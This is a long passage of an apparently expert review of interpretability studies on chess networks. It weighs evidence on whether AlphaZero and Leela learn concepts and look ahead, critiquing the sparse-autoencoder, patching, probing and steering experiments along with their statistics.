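The final test had three phases and involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each puzzle on their own. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Each player received puzzles from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

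| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(For the fourth player the paper prints +6%, but the counts give 9 points.)

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Almost half of the gain came from the player who started at zero. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

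Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the counts, but the standard error looks too small. Eight concepts rose, two fell and three were unchanged, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest standard error these counts allow is about 0.32, which requires five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but far weaker than the reported figures suggest.

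The paper describes no control group that studied unrelated puzzles before the final test, and comparing the players with each other doesn't help because each had a different set of concepts. This matters because a strong player who has seen a dozen puzzles with quiet, strange-looking answers in the second phase may start to look for such moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but argue that players of this calibre search for unobvious ideas anyway and are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, but nobody measured it. They also mention that the puzzles differ in difficulty, and with four puzzles per concept in each phase, a random division can easily be uneven. Teaching half the players one concept and half another, then testing everyone on both, could address both problems.

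The abstract of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) on the site of Schut's research group describes the study as preliminary and a proof of concept. That seems right, since world champions are scarce. They missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, which is remarkable.

In a puzzle from one of the concepts, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3 on White's 9th turn. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting positions differ only in that pawn, which is one square further forward in AlphaZero's line. Its advance weakens the black king's shelter, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice loses.

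In the second puzzle, AlphaZero plays its queen to d2. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4, and places the queen better if White later pushes a pawn to b4. In AlphaZero's line, that push comes on the 11th move, counting each player's turns separately. The first two reasons apply immediately, so a network that accounted only for them might well find the queen move too. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

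### Whose foresight is it?

AlphaZero preferred Qc1 after its tree search had explored the moves that follow it, so the choice is no evidence of foresight in the network alone. The vectors aren't evidence of it either, because their constraints begin at s_1, after the first move. The constraints leave out h(s_0), which would cancel anyway because both lines start from s_0.

A vector describes something the network detects in the positions that good lines lead to, whether or not it predicted those positions. If the vector also passes the teachability filter, another network can learn from examples to find the best moves in the positions the vector groups together. This is not true of most directions in the 16,384-dimensional space.

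The teaching experiment gives more direct evidence about the root position than the vectors do. The student sees only starting positions and the probabilities that the teacher's policy gives to the first move, not *v* or the chosen and rejected lines. Yet the researchers grouped those positions by what happens later in their lines, and the student's training carried over to new members of the group. Something in the starting positions must therefore indicate which first move is right. The student could have learned a heuristic, such as bringing the queen back when an attack has stalled, or it could have become better at working out consequences. Either would raise its agreement with the teacher. The prototypes were also divided at random, so similar positions may have ended up in both the training and test sets, in which case even a shallow resemblance could explain the transfer.

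Schut and colleagues present their work as explaining decisions that AlphaZero makes with its search, whereas earlier research studied agents that act without one. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) separates two stages: locating a concept in a model and verifying that the concept influences what the model does. For look-ahead, the second stage would mean changing h(s_0) along *v* with the search switched off and checking whether the network's preference shifts from Rxh5 to Qc1.

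## Can a sparse autoencoder separate the plan from the position?

Schut and colleagues fit one vector at a time and require it to favour the chosen line at every depth. Poupart trains a whole dictionary of features on pairs of lines, without deciding beforehand what any feature should mean. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Leela would probably use much of its dictionary for pieces and squares. The contrastive version should divide the dictionary into common features *c*, which represent what two lines share, and differentiating features *d*, which represent how they differ.

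The autoencoder encodes each line separately. It receives the root's activation joined to a later one and produces c⁺ and d⁺ for the optimal line, c⁻ and d⁻ for the suboptimal one. Besides the usual penalties for poor reconstruction and for using many features, training minimises

L_contrast = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero when every common feature is equally strong on both lines. Features can't be negative, so the second term is zero when each differentiating feature is silent on at least one of the lines.

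A dictionary whose common features never responded to anything would satisfy the first term perfectly. To prevent this, Poupart also requires the common features to rebuild h(s_0) by themselves. A linear classifier then tries to tell from *d* which line a sample came from, with the loss

L_± = −log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻))

Here P(d) is the probability the classifier gives to "optimal". A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 2·log 2, or about 1.39, and one that is confident and right has a loss near zero. The paper writes this as a loss, but the training objective on Poupart's workshop poster leaves it out, so the classifier may have influenced the features during training or only been used to evaluate them.

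### A dictionary with four features

Take the knight puzzle at depth 2, where Black has captured on g6 in one line and answered a quiet move in the other. Suppose the dictionary has these features:

| Feature | Optimal line | Suboptimal line | Contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁: black king on h8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| c₂: White's material | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| d₁: open h-file | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| d₂: danger to the black king | 4 | 1 | 4 |

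The loss is 5, mostly because the black king is in some danger on both lines. With a larger dictionary, training could split the danger into a common feature of strength 1 on both lines and a differentiating feature of strength 3 on the optimal line and 0 on the other. If both features point in the same direction in activation space, they still add up to 4 and 1, so the reconstruction doesn't change. Splitting the material in the same way brings the contrast loss to zero. The differentiating features then contain only the activation difference (more danger, an open file, less material).

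The encoder can't compute this split directly, because it receives one line at a time and has no information about how much danger there is on the other. It does receive the root both times, so a common feature can match exactly most easily by depending only on h(s_0). The differentiating features then describe what has changed since the root, such as an open h-file or a missing knight, neither of which is a plan.

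This is a problem for the method's main purpose. If Leela already represents the rook's arrival on h4 before it plays the sacrifice, that representation is part of h(s_0), which is identical for both lines, so the common features have to reconstruct it. Training therefore pushes a plan that exists at the moment of choice into *c*, together with the pieces and squares, while Poupart expects to find "planning concepts contained in d". A linear score cancels the root, whereas the autoencoder keeps it, but in *c* rather than *d*.

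### Optimal according to whom?

The positions come from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a tournament for chess engines. Poupart skipped the prepared openings and at least the first ten moves by each player, then sampled lines from 200,000 random boards for training and 20,000 for testing.

Poupart chose the weights in the formula that picks the "optimal" moves by playing each version against the network's raw policy, using four networks of different strength. The best version weighted value and policy equally and ignored game length. Its average score was −0.05, where 0 is an even match, and its score with the strongest network was −0.15. Choosing by value alone scored −0.55. The "optimal" lines are therefore no better than the ones Leela's raw policy would have played, and possibly a little worse.

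The suboptimal lines have a different weakness, because the sampling appears to exclude the best moves of both players. If White makes a mistake and Black makes one in return, the position may be as good for White as the one on the optimal line. "Suboptimal" then describes how the game reached the position, which may not be possible to tell from the position alone.

The trained autoencoder uses 2,048 features to reconstruct the 256-number activation at each square of the board. On average, 73 features (about 3.6%) are active at once. The reconstruction has an R² of 0.81, so it misses 19% of the variation in the activations. The contrast loss was still 10.7 at the end of training, so the two kinds of feature were only partly separated.

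These figures are almost identical on boards the autoencoder had not seen. This would be reassuring if the unseen boards came from other games, but Poupart describes the boards only as random. The 200,000 training boards came from 20,000 games, about ten per game, so an unseen board may well closely resemble a training board from the same game.

### Can the features tell the lines apart?

Poupart trained a linear classifier on each part of the dictionary and on the whole. Precision is the share of samples the classifier labelled optimal that were optimal, recall is the share of optimal samples it identified, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column can be calculated from the other figures if the two classes are the same size.

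| Features | F1 | Precision | Recall | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (*c*) | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 54% |
| Differentiating (*d*) | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 57% |
| Both | 0.578 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 58% |

With equal classes, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5. Always answering "optimal" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than any F1 in the table, so F1 is a poor measure here. Accuracy is easier to judge, and the classifier on *d* was right about 57% of the time. It recognised 55.7% of the optimal samples, and its precision of 57.5% implies that it mislabelled about 41% of the suboptimal ones.

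Poupart writes that the classifier did better with the common features, but the table shows the opposite on all three measures. The table's result fits the design, because if the common features matched perfectly, both members of a pair would get the same score and the classifier would be right exactly half the time. However, the advantage of *d* over *c* is only about three percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error.

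It also gives no result for the same classifier on Leela's raw activations, so we can't tell whether the dictionary made the lines easier or harder to tell apart. There is a real possibility that it made them harder. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compared dictionary features with raw activations in a transformer trained on sequences with known transition probabilities.

The error in the recovered probabilities was higher with a sparse autoencoder's features than with raw activations, at 0.258 versus 0.221 on sequences of medium difficulty and 0.416 versus 0.360 on hard ones.

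In Poupart's favour, each sample covers a single square, and an empty square on the far side of the board can hardly show whether a player has just made a bad move. If the classifier also judged squares one by one, a weak signal on each could add up to a strong one over all 64. Poupart reports no figure for whole boards.

Another check grouped the test samples into clusters and used entropy to measure how evenly each cluster mixed optimal and suboptimal samples. The paper reports average entropies of 2.5 for clusters based on *c* and 2.9 for those based on *d*, which is impossible because a label with two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit. The neighbouring column, for trajectories, lists 0.57 and 0.62, so the two columns were probably swapped. If so, the clusters based on *d* mix optimal and suboptimal samples slightly more than those based on *c*, the opposite of the intended result,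 although the difference is much smaller than the variation between clusters.

### Protected kings and threatening rooks

Poupart presents two features in detail and calls them cherry-picked. The first seems to concern protection. On one board, it activates on the king, on a square where kings traditionally shelter, and on the path between them. On another, the black king is in danger, and Poupart suggests bringing back the queen might be a safe move. The second seems to concern rook threats. It activates on a square from which a black rook could give check and, elsewhere, on a knight that a white rook should take.

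Both boards for each feature come from the 16 samples on which it was strongest, so they don't show what it does on other samples. A rook's threat to capture a knight is also a fact about the present position. A network needs to represent which squares a rook attacks whether or not it has a plan for the rook.

Chess makes it fairly easy to check the names given to features, because the rules determine whether a rook attacks a square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposed board games as a test bed for sparse autoencoders for a similar reason. *Playing Dumb* (2026) compares its features for the chess network Maia-2 with 93 labelled concepts, and checks that the network still chooses nearly the same moves when it runs on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder.

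Lin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for features of a newer Leela network. One feature marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could soon give check. The rule held 98.3% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 39.5% of the squares that fit the rule. The description is therefore accurate but too broad, which a few strongly activating examples would not have revealed.

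Some of Poupart's other features are unwanted. One responds mostly to the corner square a1, regardless of the position. Another is active on almost every square of one trajectory and inactive on a different one, so it works like an entry in a lookup table. Of the common features, 153 were active on fewer than 0.1% of samples. None of the differentiating features were that rare, but 119 were active on more than 10% of samples, which makes them hard to connect with any particular plan.

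Flipping the board for Black can also make a feature respond on the wrong square. The a1 feature, for example, sometimes responds on a8. Comparing lines at equal depth doesn't fully solve this, because the autoencoder's input also joins each later position to the root, and at odd depths the two show the board from opposite sides. Poupart noticed that features could mean different things for White and Black, and suggested pairing roots with Black to move only with later boards where Black is also to move.

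### Removing features one at a time

The paper contains no causal test, such as changing a feature to see whether Leela would choose a different move. According to Poupart's project page, reviewers for a mechanistic interpretability workshop raised this, along with classifier scores "barely above threshold levels", the small number of examples and the lack of a comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders.

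The poster for that workshop added an experiment in which Poupart replaced Leela's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, removed each feature in turn, and measured perplexity on Lichess puzzles. Perplexity rises as the network gives less probability to the right moves. According to the poster, removing contrastive features damaged puzzle play more than removing an ordinary autoencoder's features did, but damaged the reconstruction less. The poster shows this in a density plot and gives no summary statistics.

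If the difference is real, the contrastive features capture more of what Leela needs to solve puzzles. That could include plans, but also undefended pieces, exposed kings and anything else that helps identify a good move. Half of the autoencoder's input is a later position, which is not available when the network chooses its move. The poster doesn't explain what filled that half in this experiment.

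Poupart has not revised the paper since June 2024. In a December 2024 blog post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, Poupart calls the paper "preliminary work" and plans to reproduce the experiments of Jenner and colleagues in lczerolens, a library for analysing Leela's networks. The post has headings for the reproductions, but the text under each reads "Empty for now".

### Dictionaries for sequences

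Other researchers have since built sparse autoencoders that account for the order of events, mostly for language models. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) also divides the dictionary in two. One fifth of the features should stay similar from one token to the next, and the rest are free to vary. The loss requires the stable features to be more similar between neighbouring tokens than between tokens from different texts, because otherwise they could become constant.

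Replacing this with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbours, which is close to Poupart's first term, lowered accuracy by 0.07 for probes of a text's subject and by 0.10 for probes of which text a token came from. The chess equivalent would require the common features of two lines from one root to be more alike than those of lines from different roots. Poupart's requirement that *c* rebuild the root already partly has this effect.

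The same researchers compared the answers people chose with those they rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. Some of the distinguishing features concerned violence or crime, as one would hope. Others concerned quotations and formal language, because the rejected answers tended to be longer. A dictionary trained on good and bad chess lines could pick up similar incidental differences, such as how many pieces have been captured.

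Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate what each step of a written solution adds. They give the decoder all the earlier steps, so the features need only supply what is new. On school mathematics problems, a probe on the features of their Qwen-based version predicted a step's length to within about 2 tokens, compared with 28 for a simple baseline. It also classified steps as correct or incorrect with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for the baseline. They conclude that language models partly encode whether a step is correct before writing it.

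The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the encoder receives the finished step as input and its features should therefore reveal how long the step was. The encoder is also a fine-tuned copy of a language model, so its features describe the text and not necessarily the state of the model that wrote it.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a split that may suit plans better. It divides each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier activations and a part that is new. In the language models it studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that the signal along a feature's direction outlasts the token that triggered it, and that it fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

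In an agent with memory, a plan it made earlier and still follows should belong to the predictable part, and a change of plan should appear as something new. But any surprise in the environment would also appear as new, and a document's topic would also belong to the predictable part because it persists, even though nobody planned it.

A more direct way to study pairs is to train the autoencoder on the differences themselves. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for images, subtracting the representation of a wrong image from that of the right one. For trajectories, the input would be δ_t. This design is simpler than Poupart's and directly gives the features that distinguish the two trajectories, but it discards the root.

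Research on robots mostly compares groups of runs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains 2,048 features on 500 attempts at robot tasks and looks for features associated with success or failure. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a baseline that averages each feature within each of two classes of runs and steers the robot with the difference. Because these comparisons average over classes, a feature can stand out because one class contains easier starting positions. Comparing pairs of runs that share a root would rule out that explanation.

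*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extracts events from the robot's behaviour without using the autoencoder, then scores features against them. The same approach could work in chess, where the events would be the squares that pieces land on several moves later. It would need only the features of h(s_0), and it would give common features the same chance of scoring well as differentiating ones.

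## Does a chess network consider later moves before it chooses one?

Evidence of foresight has to come from the position before the move, and Leela's design makes that position unusually easy to study. Its network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, as a language model does for each fragment of text, and the squares exchange information at every layer. The network computes a move's final score from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

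Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might treat future moves the same way. If so, in the knight puzzle, information about the mate should be on d4, where the rook stands, or on h4, where it will land. They tested this on a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. An edited position has no real game history, so they first trained the network further until it played equally well without the previous boards as input.

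### Puzzles that a small network gets wrong

Many positions need no look-ahead, because the right move is obvious from the way the pieces stand. The researchers therefore used a second, much smaller Leela network to filter these out. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability, or if the large network gave any of them less than 50%. The opponent's reply had to be easy even for the small network to predict, because otherwise the 3rd move would be unpredictable. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

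In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. The results are therefore mostly about sacrifices, and nearly all the effects are weaker in the other puzzles.

The small network also helped to choose the edits. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept the boards that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% and passed its other tests, then chose the one that changed the small network's policy least. The small network has only 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela, so Leela could be using heuristics that are far too complex for the small network.

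### From h6 to h4 to g6

When Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, the square that mattered most changed with depth. In the early layers it was the edited square, inevitably, because the two boards differ only there. In the last layers it was the square where the 1st move lands, from which the network computes that move's score. In between, around layer 10, the landing square of the 3rd move stood out. Patching it lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to about 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, usually 61 of them, averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

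In the knight puzzle, the edit is on h6, between the rook's future square, h4, and the black king. Its effect appears first on h6, then on h4, and finally on g6, where the knight lands. A player would reason in the same order: something has changed on the h-file, so the rook may no longer give mate from h4, so the sacrifice may not work. A detector for this pattern could have sent the information directly from h6 to g6. The intermediate step at h4 is therefore some evidence for look-ahead, though a pattern detector might also combine its conditions there.

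The landing square of the 2nd move had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the 1st move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's move look worse.

### One attention weight

Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much the first square takes from the second, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, 360 in all. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

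In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of the 3rd move to the landing square of the 1st. In the knight puzzle, that would be from h4 to g6. When the researchers set this single weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

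Any explanation requires some transfer of this kind. The score of the knight move depends only on the knight's two squares, so whatever Leela uses from h4 must reach one of them. The pattern explanation doesn't predict that one head would account for so much of the transfer in puzzles with different pieces on different squares. However, where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect, so L12H12 may have a different function in those positions.

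Another group of heads seems to handle what happens after the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could carry information about which squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked attention from other squares to the 3rd move's landing square in the heads for the piece that moves there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking attention in the heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect. This result is harder to explain by a simple pattern than the patching result, because the rook is not yet on h4 and has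 no attacks from there to detect. A pattern detailed enough to explain it would still have to include those attacks.

### Reading the 3rd move

The structure of L12H12 suggested a probe. Let h_y be the activation on square *y*, and t_1 and t_3 the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The probe computes

P(t_3 = y | t_1) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t_1} + c )

where U and V are small trained matrices, c is a constant and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Each candidate square gets a score from its own activation and that of the square where the 1st move lands, much as an attention head computes its weights. After layer 12, the probe named the right square in 92% of the puzzles it had not trained on. The same probe on a network with random weights reached 15%.

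The comparison shows that the information is there because of training. It is weaker evidence of how the network obtained the information, since a detector for rook mates on the h-file would also mark h4.

With the probe and the patches, Jenner and colleagues come close to the direct test for foresight at the root, but they never replaced the representation of one 3rd move with that of another to see whether Leela would then choose the first move that leads to the substituted move. They add in the published version that the results also hold for the value output, probably because it shares most of the network with the policy.

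### Out to the 7th move

Cruz repeated these experiments on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by a code with one digit per move, in which moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight puzzle is 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. A line is 122 if White captures the piece that Black has just moved, and 123 if all three moves land on different squares.

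Patching the 3rd move's square had the largest effect in 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. For the 5th move, the effect depended on the pattern of the 3rd, 4th and 5th moves. It was strong in 11223, where the player sacrifices material on the 3rd move and then plays elsewhere, moderate in 11234, and almost absent in 11233.

L12H12 follows the same rule. In 11223, it carries information from the 5th move's square directly to the 1st move's square, and also to the 3rd's. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a sequence (a piece lands, the opponent takes it, the next move lands elsewhere) wherever it occurs in the line. The rule has exceptions, such as 12334, where the head carries information from the 3rd move instead of the predicted 5th.

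Leela uses the same head for an immediate sacrifice and for a sacrifice two moves later, which counts against the idea that it has memorised each combination separately. But the mechanism is narrower than what a chess player would call calculation, because it depends on where the opponent moves. Other heads matter more in other cases, such as L12H12 when the line ends in checkmate and L12H17 when it doesn't.

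The network seems to look ahead to about the 7th move at most. Cruz had only about 2,200 puzzles with lines this long, and had to relax the filter to get that many. Patching the 7th move's square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. Cruz shows probe results for the type in which the player's four moves all go to different squares, and there the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

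The results for the opponent's moves, the 2nd and 4th, are puzzling. Probes can read these moves from the activations, but patching their squares had, again, no notable effect. In puzzles of type 12345, the probe predicted the 4th move less accurately than the 5th, although a player who works through a line in order has to choose the 4th move first. Leela may instead represent a 5th move that works against several replies, or find its own moves without working out the opponent's moves in between.

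### Two lines in one position

All these puzzles have one best line, so they can't show whether Leela compares it with another. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which the network's probability is split between two lines. Leela had to give at least 30% to each of two first moves and, after either one, at least 70% to a single reply and then at least 70% to a single 3rd move. One of the lines had to be the principal variation, and that variation could not end in checkmate. The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, because otherwise patching a square would disturb both lines. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles met these and a few other conditions.

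With the two lines labeled A and B, disturbing the square of B's 1st move consistently raised the log odds of A's 1st move. This is expected, because the network computes B's score from that square. Disturbing the landing square of B's 3rd move often raised the log odds of A's 1st move too, which is more interesting. Both effects also held with A and B swapped. A problem late in one line therefore tends to make Leela switch to the other.

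Cruz's puzzles provide the closest comparison yet of two branches within a single pass through the network. Subtracting one paired trajectory from the other cancels the starting position they share, but Cruz's puzzles give Leela only that position, before either line has begun. The same set of activations must therefore contain whatever Leela represents about both lines. Each activation belongs to a square, and the two lines use different squares, so an experimenter can disrupt the activations for one line without disrupting those for the other. Because there is only one board, no subtraction is necessary, and differences in material or in whose turn it is can't interfere.

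The result nevertheless does not show that Leela compares the lines. Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering only B's score raises A's probability. Suppose Leela gives 45% to each first move and 10% to all the rest, and a patch lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score. B's share before rescaling falls from 0.45 to 0.45 · e^(−1), about 0.17. The total is now about 0.72, so A's probability rises to 0.45/0.72, or about 63%, and its log odds rise from −0.20 to 0.53. Two separate pattern detectors, one for each first move, could produce the same shift without comparing the lines.

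Testing whether the lines interact would require the scores before they become probabilities. If A's own score rose when the end of B was disturbed, information would have to be passing between the branches. Cruz reports log odds, which can't show this. The attention weights suggest that information mostly doesn't pass between branches. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 moved information from each 3rd move to the 1st move of the same line, but moved no significant information from one line to the other. Cruz did find information moving between lines in positions composed by hand, where two different first moves each lead to mate on the 3rd. None of the Lichess puzzles were like this, so the observation rests on a few artificial examples.

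The sample is also small. Cruz plots results for 267 puzzles of four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in each. Cruz estimates that Leela clearly preferred one of the two moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

Search consists of generating plans, evaluating them and selecting one. Cruz's experiment is evidence that Leela generates plans, or at least fragments of two lines, and it shows that later squares influence the selection. It doesn't establish whether Leela estimates where each line leads or only detects, separately for each first move, that something later supports that move.

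### Solutions that the last layers discard

Cruz noticed that L12H12 carried information along the best line even in some puzzles where Leela preferred a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They used the logit lens to read out a policy after every layer, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping the normalisation steps in between, and feeding the result into the usual policy output.

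The intermediate policies play coherent but weak chess. In a tournament among them, the policy read from the input alone was rated 351, the one from the second-to-last layer 1670, and the full network 2268. The favored moves change in a recognisable order across the layers. In one puzzle, they shift from greedy captures to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the correct sacrifice.

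Leela sometimes ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead.

An intermediate layer could also find the right move by chance. For example, a layer that rates checks highly will solve some puzzles in which the answer is a check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still find the 3rd move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the landing squares of the later moves did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the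 puzzles they could test.

A stricter question is whether the intermediate solution *depends* on look-ahead. In 2,068 of the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single L12H12 weight from the 3rd move to the 1st displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%. Cutting both the single L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a backup head, L13H3, raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. Until someone traces those routes, the experiment gives direct support in only a minority of these puzzles for the claim that the network found the solution by look-ahead and then lost it.

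### What replaces the sacrifice

To find out what the last layers change, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts such as king safety and threats, as an old version of Stockfish measures them. If c(s) is the amount of a concept in position *s*, s_m the position after move *m*, and π_ℓ(m) the probability that layer ℓ gives to the move, then

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · (c(s_m) − c(s))

is the change in the concept that one can expect if layer ℓ chooses the move. Earlier layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. In the last few layers, the preference shifts towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

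They then steered against this shift. For each concept, they found the direction *v* in which a small change of the activations most increases the full network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions, and replaced the activation *h* on every square with

h′ = h + α · H · v

where H is the average size of the activations at that layer and α the strength. The best setting made the network care less about the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 at the second-to-last layer. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions helped far less.

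Some of the 71.7% may come from making the network bolder, rather than from recovering calculated solutions that caution had suppressed. Tactical puzzles reward aggression, so boldness should help whether or not the network has looked ahead. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It solved a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in that set, 62.4%, which suggests that there were some calculated solutions to recover.

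When the researchers steered at an early layer instead, the probability of the right move stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. This also suggests that the steering weakened the override more than it improved the solution.

The training objective does not explain the override. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the tree search that supplies the policy's training targets, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move on average. The last layer also corrects some errors. On puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the right move first in only 76.7%. The complete program recovers most of the forgotten solutions quickly, finding 53.7% after evaluating at most 8 positions and 99.1% with a limit of 2,048.

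Forgotten puzzles complicate the building of trajectory pairs. If the labels come from the raw policy's choice, the line that the network has looked ahead along is labeled "rejected".

### Does the network's evaluation register the win?

The reader who debated multi-move patterns with Jenner later published *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which compares Leela's policy and value outputs. If the policy picks the first move of a mating combination because the network has found the mate, the value output should show that the game is nearly won. The value may stay low if the policy has only matched a promising pattern.

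The reader collected chess problems by human composers, which don't look like ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela chose that move in just over half of them. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the mating problems it solved and around 30% in those it didn't, regardless of how many moves the mate took. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to almost zero, even though White was winning and Leela had picked the right move. Leela solved problems with longer mates at least as often as those with shorter ones, and perhaps more often.

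The lack of a penalty for depth is weak evidence against look-ahead. Some of these mates take White eight or nine moves, far beyond the 7th move when both players' moves are counted, so a network with Leela's apparent range would have to guess. The composer also has less room, or at least less need, for a surprising first move in a long problem. The low estimates for short mates are stronger evidence against look-ahead, because a network that has found mate on the 3rd move should estimate a near-certain win.

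Jenner replied that many of the problems were probably too hard, and that Leela often chose the right first move because it looked natural. He meant his own filter to remove such cases. The reader had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but worried about the objection that this would select the puzzles such networks are bad at.

Sandmann and colleagues have since published the value output's estimates for Lichess puzzles that passed a filter of this kind:

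| Puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | Chance of winning after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |

The gap between solved and unsolved puzzles is much wider here than the ten points in the composed problems, as one would expect if Jenner is right. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, though, because forgotten puzzles are only one kind of unsolved puzzle. But both rows also show a jump once the right move is on the board, so even in puzzles that Leela solves, the estimate before the move doesn't fully include what the network detects one move later.

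There is an explanation for this that doesn't count against look-ahead. Suppose the value output estimates how the game will go if the network moves according to its own policy π. Then it should satisfy

V(s) = Σ_m π(m|s) · V(s_m)

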